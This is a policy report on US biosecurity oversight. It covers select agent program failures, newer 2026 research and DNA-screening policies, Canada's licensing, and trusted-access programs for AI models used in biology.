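In 2014, two of CDC's own laboratories sent out dangerous pathogens by mistake. In June, staff at one sent anthrax they believed was dead to colleagues who worked with fewer precautions. A worker discovered the error after noticing bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. Dozens of employees were potentially exposed, but none became ill. The other laboratory had accidentally contaminated a flu sample with a dangerous bird flu virus and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists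 there discovered the mistake after their chickens died, and CDC's leaders did not hear about it for about six weeks.

On July 11, 2014, CDC halted shipments of its most hazardous biological materials. A GAO report released five days later described oversight of high-containment laboratories as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. That month, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus. Only one laboratory in the country was supposed to have smallpox, one of the most tightly controlled organisms in the world. The vials were not on any inventory, so an inventory check could not have shown that they were missing.

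The Army's failure lasted longest. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. According to GAO testimony, the site had shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. During that time, inspectors had several chances, from renewal inspections alone, to notice that the Army's method of killing the bacteria did not always work.

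This case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on the official figures. For 12 years, a registered laboratory sent out live anthrax, which reached people who had not necessarily passed an FBI check. The annual figures for thefts and losses did not reflect this, because the Army's records described the samples as dead. Nobody is known to have misused them, but the fact that recipients didn't know the samples were live may have protected the public as much as any rule did.

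The program's count of similar mistakes was also incomplete. It had identified ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which a laboratory failed to kill a select agent completely. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* identified 11 more. The program had missed more than half of the known cases, mainly because the reporting form had no question about them.

These discoveries came from a watchdog, a laboratory worker, the recipients of two shipments and people who came across a forgotten box, not from federal inspectors on routine visits. Such cases alone are not a fair test of inspections, because problems that inspectors find early rarely make the news. In 2015 inspectors often found poor planning documents and weak safety practices, according to CIDRAP's *Federal report discloses incidents in high-containment labs*. Inspectors are evidently good at finding problems that leave a trace in a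 document or a room, but they are much worse at finding what a laboratory has hidden or does not know about, which would include a careful theft.

The government fixed some of the weaknesses. It now requires laboratories to prove that their methods for killing pathogens work, which imposes the considerable burden described earlier. Inspection reports have also become more punctual. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, the internal review that followed the 2014 incidents, found that 20 to 30 percent of final reports missed the 30-day target, which delayed repairs. The government took longer to address a conflict of interest. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a later review with the same main title, GAO objected that some agencies could still oversee their own laboratories.

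### What 25 quiet years can prove

Because attacks are rare, even a complete record of them would be weak evidence of whether the rules prevented any. Suppose that, without any rules, an attack with laboratory material would happen on average once in 25 years. That rate matches the 25 years up to 2001, which saw one such attack if the anthrax in the letters did come from a laboratory. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none when *m* are expected is e^(−m). Here *m* = 1, so there was about a 37 percent chance of 25 years without an attack even if the rules did nothing.

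The table shows how much this depends on the starting assumption.

| Attacks expected in 25 years without rules | Chance of none if the rules did nothing | Chance of none if the rules halved the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 78% |
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 14% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because a single attack in 25 years is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per 25 years. The timing also makes the record hard to interpret. Congress passed the rules because an attack had just happened, and a quiet period usually follows a rare event whatever anyone does.

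With no attacks in 25 years, the highest yearly rate that the data do not rule out is about 0.12, or one attack every eight years. At that rate, three attacks would be expected in 25 years, and the chance of seeing none would be 5 percent. This upper limit is three times the assumed rate before the rules, which was one attack in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. The record therefore does not rule out that attacks have become more likely. Only after about 75 years without an attack would the limit fall to the old rate.

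The 25 years without an attack are still some evidence that the rules work. The chance of no attacks would have been 100 percent if the rules had removed the risk entirely, and 37 percent if they had no effect. Someone who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the rules removed the risk at about 73 percent. But few people hold either extreme view, and the evidence barely helps in choosing between more realistic ones. Rules that halved the risk would have made 25 years without an attack only about 1.6 times as likely as rules that did nothing.

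### The argument over cause

Since the absence of attacks settles so little, the argument depends mostly on how the rules would stop somebody.

Supporters of the controls can point first to the rules on transfers, which have closed the mail-order route that Larry Wayne Harris used to get plague bacteria. This matters most for stopping people like Harris, who have some training but no laboratory of their own, and who far outnumber insiders at registered institutions.

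The rules also reduced the number of places that hold dangerous germs and gave the FBI a list of holders, which it lacked in 2001. The list would let investigators start faster, which might help them catch an attacker before a second mailing. It should also deter insiders, who know that the government has their names and that geneticists can compare a weapon with their laboratory's stocks. The police no longer have to wait for an attack or prove that someone was planning one. Morse, citing earlier work, points out that one purpose of the regulations was to create a legal basis for prosecuting people who possess these agents without registration.

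Supporters of the rules can add that the danger was probably growing, because new laboratories gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. Before 1990 the country had two laboratories at the highest containment level, and three more opened in the following decade. Another ten were open, under construction or planned within several years of the attacks, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction*. If that expansion doubled the underlying risk, the chance of going 25 years without an attack even if the rules did nothing falls from 37 percent to 14 percent, which makes luck a less plausible explanation.

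Skeptics have good answers to much of this. Most select agents occur in nature, and foreign laboratories hold them too, so a determined group does not need an American supplier. The rules might also have done little against an insider such as Ivins, the chief suspect in the 2001 attack. Deterrence works poorly on someone who expects to die or believes investigators will blame someone else. As for prosecution, the government convicted all three ricin letter writers under a 1989 ban on biological weapons that does not depend on registration.

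After 2001, the Postal Service also installed anthrax detectors in its mail centers, the FBI paid much more attention to biology, and laboratories tightened their own security because they feared being the source of the next attack. Any of these changes might have prevented an attack, and it is impossible to tell how much credit each deserves.

The skeptics are also right that the published record contains no clear example of the rules stopping a would-be attacker. The 18 people refused access in 2024 were turned down over immigration status, criminal records or charges, drug use or, in one case, a mental health ruling, and no refusal was listed as related to terrorism. But this is weaker evidence against the rules than it looks, because the record would not include someone who gave up after learning that a supplier will not ship plague without federal approval.

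The rules probably lowered the risk from outsiders, but it is much less likely that they did much to lower the risk from trusted insiders. The size of the effect on outsiders depends on how many people would otherwise have tried what Harris did, and there is no good way to count them. The government could reduce this uncertainty somewhat by publishing how many transfer requests it refuses and why, and what happened to the matters it refers to the FBI, starting with the seven from 2023. A few documented attempts would be more informative than another decade with no recorded cases.

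## Dangers outside the list, and the rules added since

The select agent list is short and specific, so a laboratory can quickly check whether it has to register. But some dangers are not on the list, or never pass through a registered laboratory.

An altered or newly designed organism may not match any entry on the list. FSAP still regulates a listed germ after most genetic changes, so drug-resistant plague bacteria would remain a select agent. But if a scientist made an unlisted virus much more dangerous, FSAP would have no authority over it until the government added it to the list, which can take years.

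FSAP's main tools are also designed for germs that come from an existing stock, which someone must buy, borrow or steal. Someone who can build the germ from ordered DNA doesn't need a stock. Researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Making a select agent this way without registration is still a crime, but there would be no transfer request to refuse and no missing vial to notice. The company that sold the DNA might be the only outsider with a chance to detect it.

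FSAP inspects laboratories that have registered or applied to register. It is unlikely to find one that has done neither, and such a laboratory isn't breaking FSAP's rules if it holds only unlisted germs.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found a working laboratory belonging to Prestige Biotech, a company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests and had no license to operate there. Officials who searched the building in 2023 found nearly 1,000 mice and thousands of vials. Some labels named HIV, the malaria parasite and the virus that causes COVID-19.

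CDC sent inspectors, who identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents by reading the labels and found no evidence of select agents. In November 2023 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party criticized CDC for refusing to test the samples, many of which were unlabeled or marked with a code. It also reported that one freezer was labeled "Ebola." Ebola virus is a Tier 1 agent, so a positive test would have made this a case of unregistered possession, which can carry a prison sentence. Local authorities had destroyed the material by then, so nobody can check whether the labels were right.

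The laws that did apply had little to do with dangerous germs. The city enforced its building code, and the county used its public health powers. Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, with selling misbranded test kits and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, and later added fraud charges. The USA PATRIOT Act's ban on holding germs without a peaceful justification can cover unlisted agents, but a company that makes diagnostic tests has an obvious peaceful reason to keep them.

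Penalties like FSAP's are still the exception in federal biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), so a private company can still keep HIV in a warehouse without telling any federal biosecurity regulator.

There may have been a second case. On January 31, 2026, police and the FBI searched a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu and removed more than 1,000 samples for testing. The search alone does not establish that the house held dangerous germs.

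No public evidence suggests that anyone at Reedley planned an attack, and the company looks more like a careless business than a weapons program. But the authorities found it because a code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose coming out of the building, and a more dangerous operation could have used the same site.

### Surplus equipment from federal laboratories

The federal government has also sold equipment that an unregistered laboratory could use. In September 2026 GAO reported that the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture had sold 1,316 pieces of unneeded laboratory equipment from 2022 through 2025. According to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'*, nine of these were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers on the Commerce Control List, which names goods that need a license for export to certain countries.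 The buyers were people and companies in the United States and Canada, and some appeared to be resellers.

The export list does not stop anyone from buying a freeze dryer inside the United States. The two departments erred by not telling the General Services Administration, which runs the sales, that the nine items were on the list. Both had concentrated on making sure the equipment was clean and had not assessed whether the sales created a biosecurity risk.

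GAO investigators also tested the system by inventing several identities, including a nonprofit organization, and using them to obtain four pieces of equipment that experts considered a possible risk. The sales had no buyer check comparable to the one for select agent transfers.

Nine items out of 1,316 is less than 1 percent, and freeze dryers and mass spectrometers have many ordinary uses. Nobody has linked the equipment to an attack, so "severe bioterrorism threat" seems too strong. The equipment missing from the export list is more worrying. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*, most of the experts GAO consulted identified 16 further types that could present a risk and are not on the list. GAO recommended better labeling of listed items, which would not address those 16 types.

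GAO also recommended that both departments regularly assess the risks of resale. All three agencies generally agreed with its advice, and the Department of Health and Human Services has begun to act on it.

### The July policy on high-risk research

In 2026 the government also tried to cover dangerous work that no list would include. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and the White House released it on July 28, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It replaces the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research but leaves FSAP's rules unchanged.

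The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. It names seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, making it resist treatment, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an extinct germ. The definition also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made a mirror organism, so no list of known germs would include one.

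The ban covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. If an outcome is merely possible, the experiment counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can fund such research only after a single independent panel has reviewed it to make sure it will not fall under the ban.

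Suppose a university microbiologist wants to test whether a common flu virus could become resistant to a new drug. Common flu viruses are not select agents, so under FSAP she could simply start. Under the July policy, she must state in writing whether her project meets either definition. If it might, she and a university committee of at least five qualified people must analyze its risks and benefits. If a federal agency then wants to fund the project, they must also write a full plan for reducing the risks and send it to the panel, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days.

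She would have much more freedom if she worked only on a computer. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing biological models and software and using them to design new agents. The exception is work that involves an "entity of concern," such as an institution in a country the government distrusts. The other rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are converging, but this places no duty on someone who designs a virus and posts the design online.

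The policy binds researchers and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences, and the agencies that provide it. An institution with such funding must also look for dangerous work that someone else pays for and report it every year. Laboratories without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new law.

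Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties apply to falsely stating that a project is harmless and to failing to recognize and report unexpected dangerous results. The panel may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work falls outside the definitions.

Applying these rules depends heavily on judgment. A project "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood," and two competent virologists could easily disagree about whether a project meets that standard. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Another scientist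 thought the government intended the policy to chill infectious disease research in general.

FSAP's experience suggests that many researchers will report projects as a precaution. It defines its restricted experiments narrowly, yet most of the requests that CDC reviewed did not need approval. The July definitions are broader and vaguer, and a scientist who answers wrongly could lose five years of funding. The panel may therefore spend much of its time on harmless projects. But researchers also have a reason not to report risks, since reporting one means months of review and a researcher who reports nothing will probably not face an audit.

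Counting from the policy's date, agencies had until November 17, 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees.

### NIH's draft biosafety policy

For nearly 50 years, NIH has issued guidelines for research with engineered DNA. They do not cover unmodified natural germs, even those more dangerous than most modified ones. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, proposes a draft policy that would replace the guidelines. It would cover laboratory research with natural germs that cause human disease, genetically modified organisms other than plants, and toxins, when the work may put human health at risk.

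Riskier work would get more oversight, and NIH says it wants to remove red tape for low-risk research. An institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research of this kind, including projects funded by companies or charities.

A company like Prestige Biotech could avoid the proposed rules by never applying to NIH. The agency recognizes this gap and asked for ideas on how to encourage laboratories outside its reach to comply voluntarily. The comment period closed on October 19, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

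The draft is mainly meant to prevent accidents. It would do less to stop deliberate misuse, although a local committee that reviews more of a university's work has more chances to notice something odd.

### The November policy on synthetic DNA

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy on synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check what customers order and who they are. The policy is aimed at people who order DNA instead of acquiring a germ. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to use approved suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

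An approved supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The screening service must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve. A new benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

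Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. NIST will now test the screening systems, including by trying to fool them, and the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against the whole institution. The requirements are phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

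The November policy does for DNA roughly what the 1996 law did for listed germs after Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague by mail. Its main weakness is that it applies only to buyers with federal funding, so someone like Harris, with no grant, could still look for a supplier that does not screen.

Many suppliers may decide to screen everyone, because they want federally funded customers and one system is simpler to run. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the same incentive could spread screening abroad, since foreign companies also want to sell to American laboratories. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut the companies that do.

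*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, describes other gaps that scientists found. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the many already in use, but they don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw the minimum length for screening as a loophole, though he still thought the policy would make misuse harder. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

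Screening still relies on lists too. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers under the 2024 framework looked for sequences that most closely matched a select agent or, for foreign orders, an agent on the export control list. HHS (2023) had already said that screening should expand to any sequence known to help cause disease, as knowledge and methods improved. NIST will now maintain the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them. It can update these more easily than the government can amend the select agent list, but it has warned that current tools might miss new sequences designed with AI.

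Congress could extend screening to every buyer. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter asking it to do so, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial reason to support a law, because it would bind competitors who now save money by not screening. Bills are before both chambers, but neither has passed.

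### Who has to follow each rule

| Rule | What it covers | Who must follow it | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | 63 listed agents and toxins | Anyone who holds them, with some exemptions | Prison, fines, loss of registration |
| July 2026 research policy | Making any biological agent more dangerous, and some research abroad | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the agencies that fund them | Loss of funding for up to five years |
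| NIH draft of August 2026 | Laboratory research with germs, modified organisms and toxins that may endanger human health | Institutions with any NIH funding | Action under the terms of NIH funding |
| November 2026 screening policy | Orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Loss of funding for up to five years |

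The three newer policies cover much more biology than FSAP does, but only FSAP binds a private company that takes no federal research money. If Prestige Biotech opened its laboratory today without such funding, none of the three would apply to it. The government chose funding conditions because a president can impose them without Congress, but a later president can remove them just as easily.

### How Canada covers private laboratories

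GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (February 2026) compared American guidance with that of ten other members of the G20 group of large economies. GAO broke the American guidance into ten components, such as risk assessment, training and inventory management, and looked for similar language in each member's documents. Canada's documents matched on all ten components and the European Union's on nine. Those of China, India and Mexico each matched fully on seven and partly on the other three. Japan's matched on none, because they cover a narrower range of agents.

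GAO compared documents. It did not examine whether anyone enforces them or judge which country's standards are better. A perfect score means only that Canada recommends or requires much the same things as the United States.

The score also does not show the most important difference, which is whether the rules are binding. GAO took its ten components from the standard American laboratory manual, which is advisory. In Canada, a laboratory generally needs a government license before it can work with any germ that poses at least a moderate risk to people, whoever pays for the work. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act sorts germs into risk groups according to how sick they make a person and how easily they spread. It lists many germs by name but also covers any unlisted germ that belongs in a regulated group. Staff who work with the most security-sensitive agents also need security clearances.

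Under a law like this, Prestige Biotech would have needed a license to grow HIV. It might well have ignored that requirement, as it ignored others, so the law might not have revealed the laboratory any sooner. But once the code enforcement officer had walked in, regulators could have acted because of the germs alone, without needing to find a select agent or a mislabeled test kit.

### Broad rules or a short list

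The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system suffers from a "streetlight effect," like someone who searches for lost keys only where the light is good. In its account, officials using each mechanism recognize only the problems that its tools can handle. When something goes wrong, the government adopts the easiest available fix and assigns it to whichever agency is convenient. The paper recommends a single agency for biosecurity and biosafety.

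Reedley fits this description. CDC looked for select agents, the Food and Drug Administration's case was about test kits, and the city could act under its building code. No federal agency was responsible for judging whether anyone should keep thousands of vials of pathogens in a warehouse. The equipment sales fit too, since the departments checked the equipment for contamination but paid little attention to who was buying it.

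The paper is less convincing about what a new agency would have achieved. It suggests that one could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. But much of the delay came from a lack of legal authority and from disagreement over what to require, and a new agency would have faced both. It would also have needed its own tools, which would have missed some dangers too.

It makes sense to keep a short list at the center of the system because scientists and prosecutors can both look up whether a germ is on it. That makes it fair to imprison someone for holding a listed germ without registration. A prison sentence for misjudging a "non-trivial likelihood" would be much harder to justify. A short list also suits a small inspectorate, since FSAP could not visit every US laboratory that grows a disease-causing germ as often as it visits its registered institutions.

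The three gaps require different amounts of judgment, which makes the choice easier. Licensing private laboratories that work with known germs requires fairly little, since experts have already sorted most of those germs by risk. A basic license with few conditions would have covered the Reedley laboratory, and the government could reserve FBI checks and frequent inspections for select agents. Many harmless laboratories would have more paperwork, however. Screening DNA orders requires more judgment, but software can clear most orders and people can examine the doubtful ones.

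Altered and newly designed organisms are hard to regulate because someone has to predict what an organism will do before it exists. A regulator who guesses wrong will either block a useful experiment or permit a dangerous one. The July policy assigns these judgments to a single panel for the whole government. The panel must publish a report on its recommendations every year, and the first one should give some idea of whether its members can agree on which experiments are too dangerous to permit.

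## Access controls for AI tools used in biology

The July policy on high-risk research mostly does not regulate purely computational work, so AI developers largely decide who can use their models for biology. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now offer trusted access. They limit an AI system's more sensitive biological abilities to users whose identity, institution and purpose someone has checked. These programs resemble the select agent system in many details, but they are based on contracts with customers.

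### What the two kinds of system can do

A biological AI tool is a model trained mainly on biological data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of proteins, and other tools design new proteins. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains why some of these tools worry biosecurity experts. A model that predicts how deadly a new virus is, or how easily it spreads, can help people develop a vaccine, but it could also help someone design a more harmful variant.

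General chatbots and agents, which learn mostly from text, can run a biological tool and do much of the work around it, such as reading papers, writing code and planning experiments. Anthropic had two Claude models design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. This has usually taken a specialist weeks or months per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical of such projects.

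Claude did this by running open-source design tools, with up to $10,000 of computing per target. An internal Anthropic model then sped up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold on average, in just under four weeks, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Anthropic is publishing the faster code. Controlling access to only general-purpose models or only biology tools will therefore miss part of what a user can do with both.

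OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a family of language models specialized for the life sciences. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test on unpublished RNA sequences, which the model could not have memorized. The best of its ten attempts to predict what the sequences do ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, though a single attempt would presumably have ranked lower. On a broader set of research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general GPT-5.4 model on only six of 11. If the general model is about as good at many tasks, restricting only the specialist model achieves less. That may be why OpenAI also runs a separate trusted access program for its mainline models.

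### The select agent system and its AI counterparts

| Part of the system | Select agents | AI models used in biology |
|---|---|---|
| List | 63 agents and toxins named in federal rules | Each company decides which of its own models and which biology questions are sensitive |
| Registration | A federal certificate for particular agents and rooms | A company approves an organization for particular models and accounts |
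| Vetting | An FBI records check and, for Tier 1 agents, the employer's judgment | A company checks identity, affiliation and purpose |
| Inspection | Federal inspectors visit, sometimes without warning | A company can monitor the use of models it hosts |
| Penalties | Loss of registration, fines and prison | Loss of access and liability under the contract |

The first four rows have no counterpart for AI in federal law, since no federal statute lists sensitive biological models, requires their holders to register, requires checks on their users or provides for inspections of usage logs. Penalties have a partial counterpart, because the ban on biological weapons also applies to someone who makes one with the help of AI.

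The select agent list is the hardest part of the US controls to copy for AI tools. Plague bacteria are recognizably the same organism in every laboratory, so a name is enough to identify them. People can't tell much about what a model can do from its name, and its abilities change when the developer updates it or a user connects it to other software. Someone has to test the model and then decide what level of ability calls for restrictions.

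Training data may suit a list better. Data for models that deal with pathogens are scarce, and a dataset is a distinct item whose holder can restrict access to it. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with enough skill and computing power can rebuild a model from its published code and data, but not if the developer keeps the data private. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science already grant tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences can get past DNA screening. But copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so an inventory would be no better at detecting the theft than it is at detecting a small theft of anthrax.

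Inspection is the one part where AI companies have an advantage over FSAP. An inspector sees a laboratory for a few days, whereas a company that hosts a model can record every request. But some AI providers offer "zero data retention," which means they keep no copy of what a customer submits. A drug company might want this to protect its trade secrets. GPT-Rosalind customers do not get it automatically. If they did, an auditor looking into a suspicious project would have much less to examine.

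### How a laboratory gets GPT-Rosalind

Suppose the microbiologist with the anthrax vaccine project wants GPT-Rosalind to help her plan experiments, and her university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. She has to go through the university's administrator or its OpenAI account team. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the steps:

1. Someone with authority to represent the university signs in and verifies the organization.
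2. That person describes the research and how the university intends to use the model.
3. OpenAI reviews the application and decides what access the university qualifies for.
4. A verified owner or administrator of the university's account accepts the terms and prices and authorizes activation.
5. The owner of the approved workspace (a shared account) gives the model to approved users.

Approval to use the model does not automatically extend to every department, just as a laboratory's FSAP registration certificate covers only the rooms listed on the form. Users may apply the model only to internal work, and they cannot share their access with outsiders or build the model into a product for customers.

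Access has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier work and includes the most capable model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organizations can use. A laboratory with Discovery access needs a further review to move to Research.

OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, although Research users have the more capable models. FSAP does the opposite and monitors people with access to Tier 1 select agents most closely. OpenAI's approach makes sense if the extra review for Research reliably identifies trustworthy organizations. It would work badly against a malicious insider, because a respected institution would pass the review and its staff would then face lighter monitoring.

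If the university had no Enterprise agreement, the microbiologist's principal investigator could apply for the Rosalind Academic Plan. It offers free seats to laboratories at US universities but does not include the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The principal investigator or another designated leader manages who in the laboratory has access. This is convenient, but the head of the laboratory may be both a user and the person in charge of the users, whereas FSAP's responsible official answers for the whole institution.

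The separate program for mainline models deals more directly with insiders. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has the customer attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, background checks "where appropriate," and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must also report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. These terms cover much of what a university must do for Tier 1 agents, but OpenAI relies largely on the customer's word. It can demand more documents, though the terms do not provide for a site visit.

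### Free access for biodefense

OpenAI also sponsors access for people working on defenses against outbreaks and attacks. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening for DNA orders, among the first users. The company has also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, and is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

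Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* explain who is involved, what they plan to do and how they will share the results. The application form has sections on responsible use and biosecurity, security and access controls, and team readiness. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and does not give detailed feedback on those it rejects. Successful applicants get free use of the API, which the Academic Plan does not include.

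Giving defenders access to a restricted model is sensible, since they may need it before attackers can get something similar. But it also increases the number of people with access, as the expansion of biodefense laboratories did after 2001. The risk is smaller with a hosted model, because the company can see what defenders ask for and cut them off, but someone with a good reason for access may still misuse it.

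### Anthropic's life sciences program

Anthropic began by restricting its strongest public models for all users. Claude Fable 5 was the first public release based on Mythos 5, a model the company had considered too risky to make public. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Fable's safeguards sent questions in some areas, including biology and chemistry, to an earlier Opus model, and AI researchers quickly objected.

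In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. Biologists could still use the company's Opus-class models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a program to let life sciences professionals use Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, said admission to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was by invitation only.

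Anthropic's program is a little closer to FSAP than OpenAI's is because the government is involved, although Anthropic has not described the government's role in detail. An invitation-only program is easier to run safely while it is small, but a qualified scientist who has not been invited cannot get in by meeting published criteria.

The Fable safeguard affects far more people than the verification program. To reserve some biology for verified users, software has to examine what everybody else asks, including people with no interest in pathogens. That is closer to pervasive oversight than anything in FSAP, which screens people only when they seek access to a select agent. The consequence for most people is mild, since they get an answer from a weaker model and the FBI is not involved.

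The safeguard was too broad at first. IntuitionLabs reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic had evidently decided that most of the questions it had been redirecting were safe for Fable to answer. Similarly, most of the restricted-experiment requests CDC reviewed did not need approval.

### Four levels of managed access

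Carter and Butchello propose a common system of access controls for developers of biological AI tools, many of whom work at universities and have no security department. They based it on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, followed by a workshop in September 2025. A developer would assign each tool to one of four risk levels, which would determine who could download the full model and who could only use it through an API.

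| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
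| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

API users at any level always face the checks that apply to recipients of the full model one level down. Their checks are lighter because the developer keeps control of a hosted model and can watch for odd requests, while someone who has the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

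The developer would choose a level by comparing the tool with published misuse scenarios for eight categories of tool. The level would be higher if the tool was trained on new experimental data that are not public, could produce designs unlike anything in nature, or could work across many kinds of organism.

The checks on users also accumulate as access becomes more sensitive. At the lowest level that requires checks, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. The next level adds a video call or government identification, and evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. For the most sensitive access, the developer also verifies the project, for example by looking at a grant or contacting a colleague.

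Even the strictest of these checks is lighter than the one for select agents, which includes a search of criminal records. DNA suppliers also go further, often asking for a biosafety officer's signature before they fill a risky order. Carter and Butchello think AI needs less checking because a design on a computer still has to be made into a physical organism. That is a fair reason for a lighter check, but it relies on someone else catching the DNA order. A private customer not covered by the November screening policy could pass a light check to use the model and then face no check when ordering the DNA.

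The checks are also poorly suited to stopping an insider, who is likely to have the credentials they require. Ivins had publications, an employer and a funded project, so he would have qualified at level 4. The checks are much better suited to stopping someone like Larry Wayne Harris, who had no institutional backing.

Another weakness is that the developer assigns the level. Few academic developers know enough about how people have made weapons, and where they have failed, to make a full assessment. Developers also have an incentive to call a tool low-risk if they want other scientists to use and cite it. The paper recommends working with biosecurity experts and setting up shared platforms to host tools and check users. A platform that handled many tools would at least apply the same standard to all of them.

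### Letting institutions vouch for users

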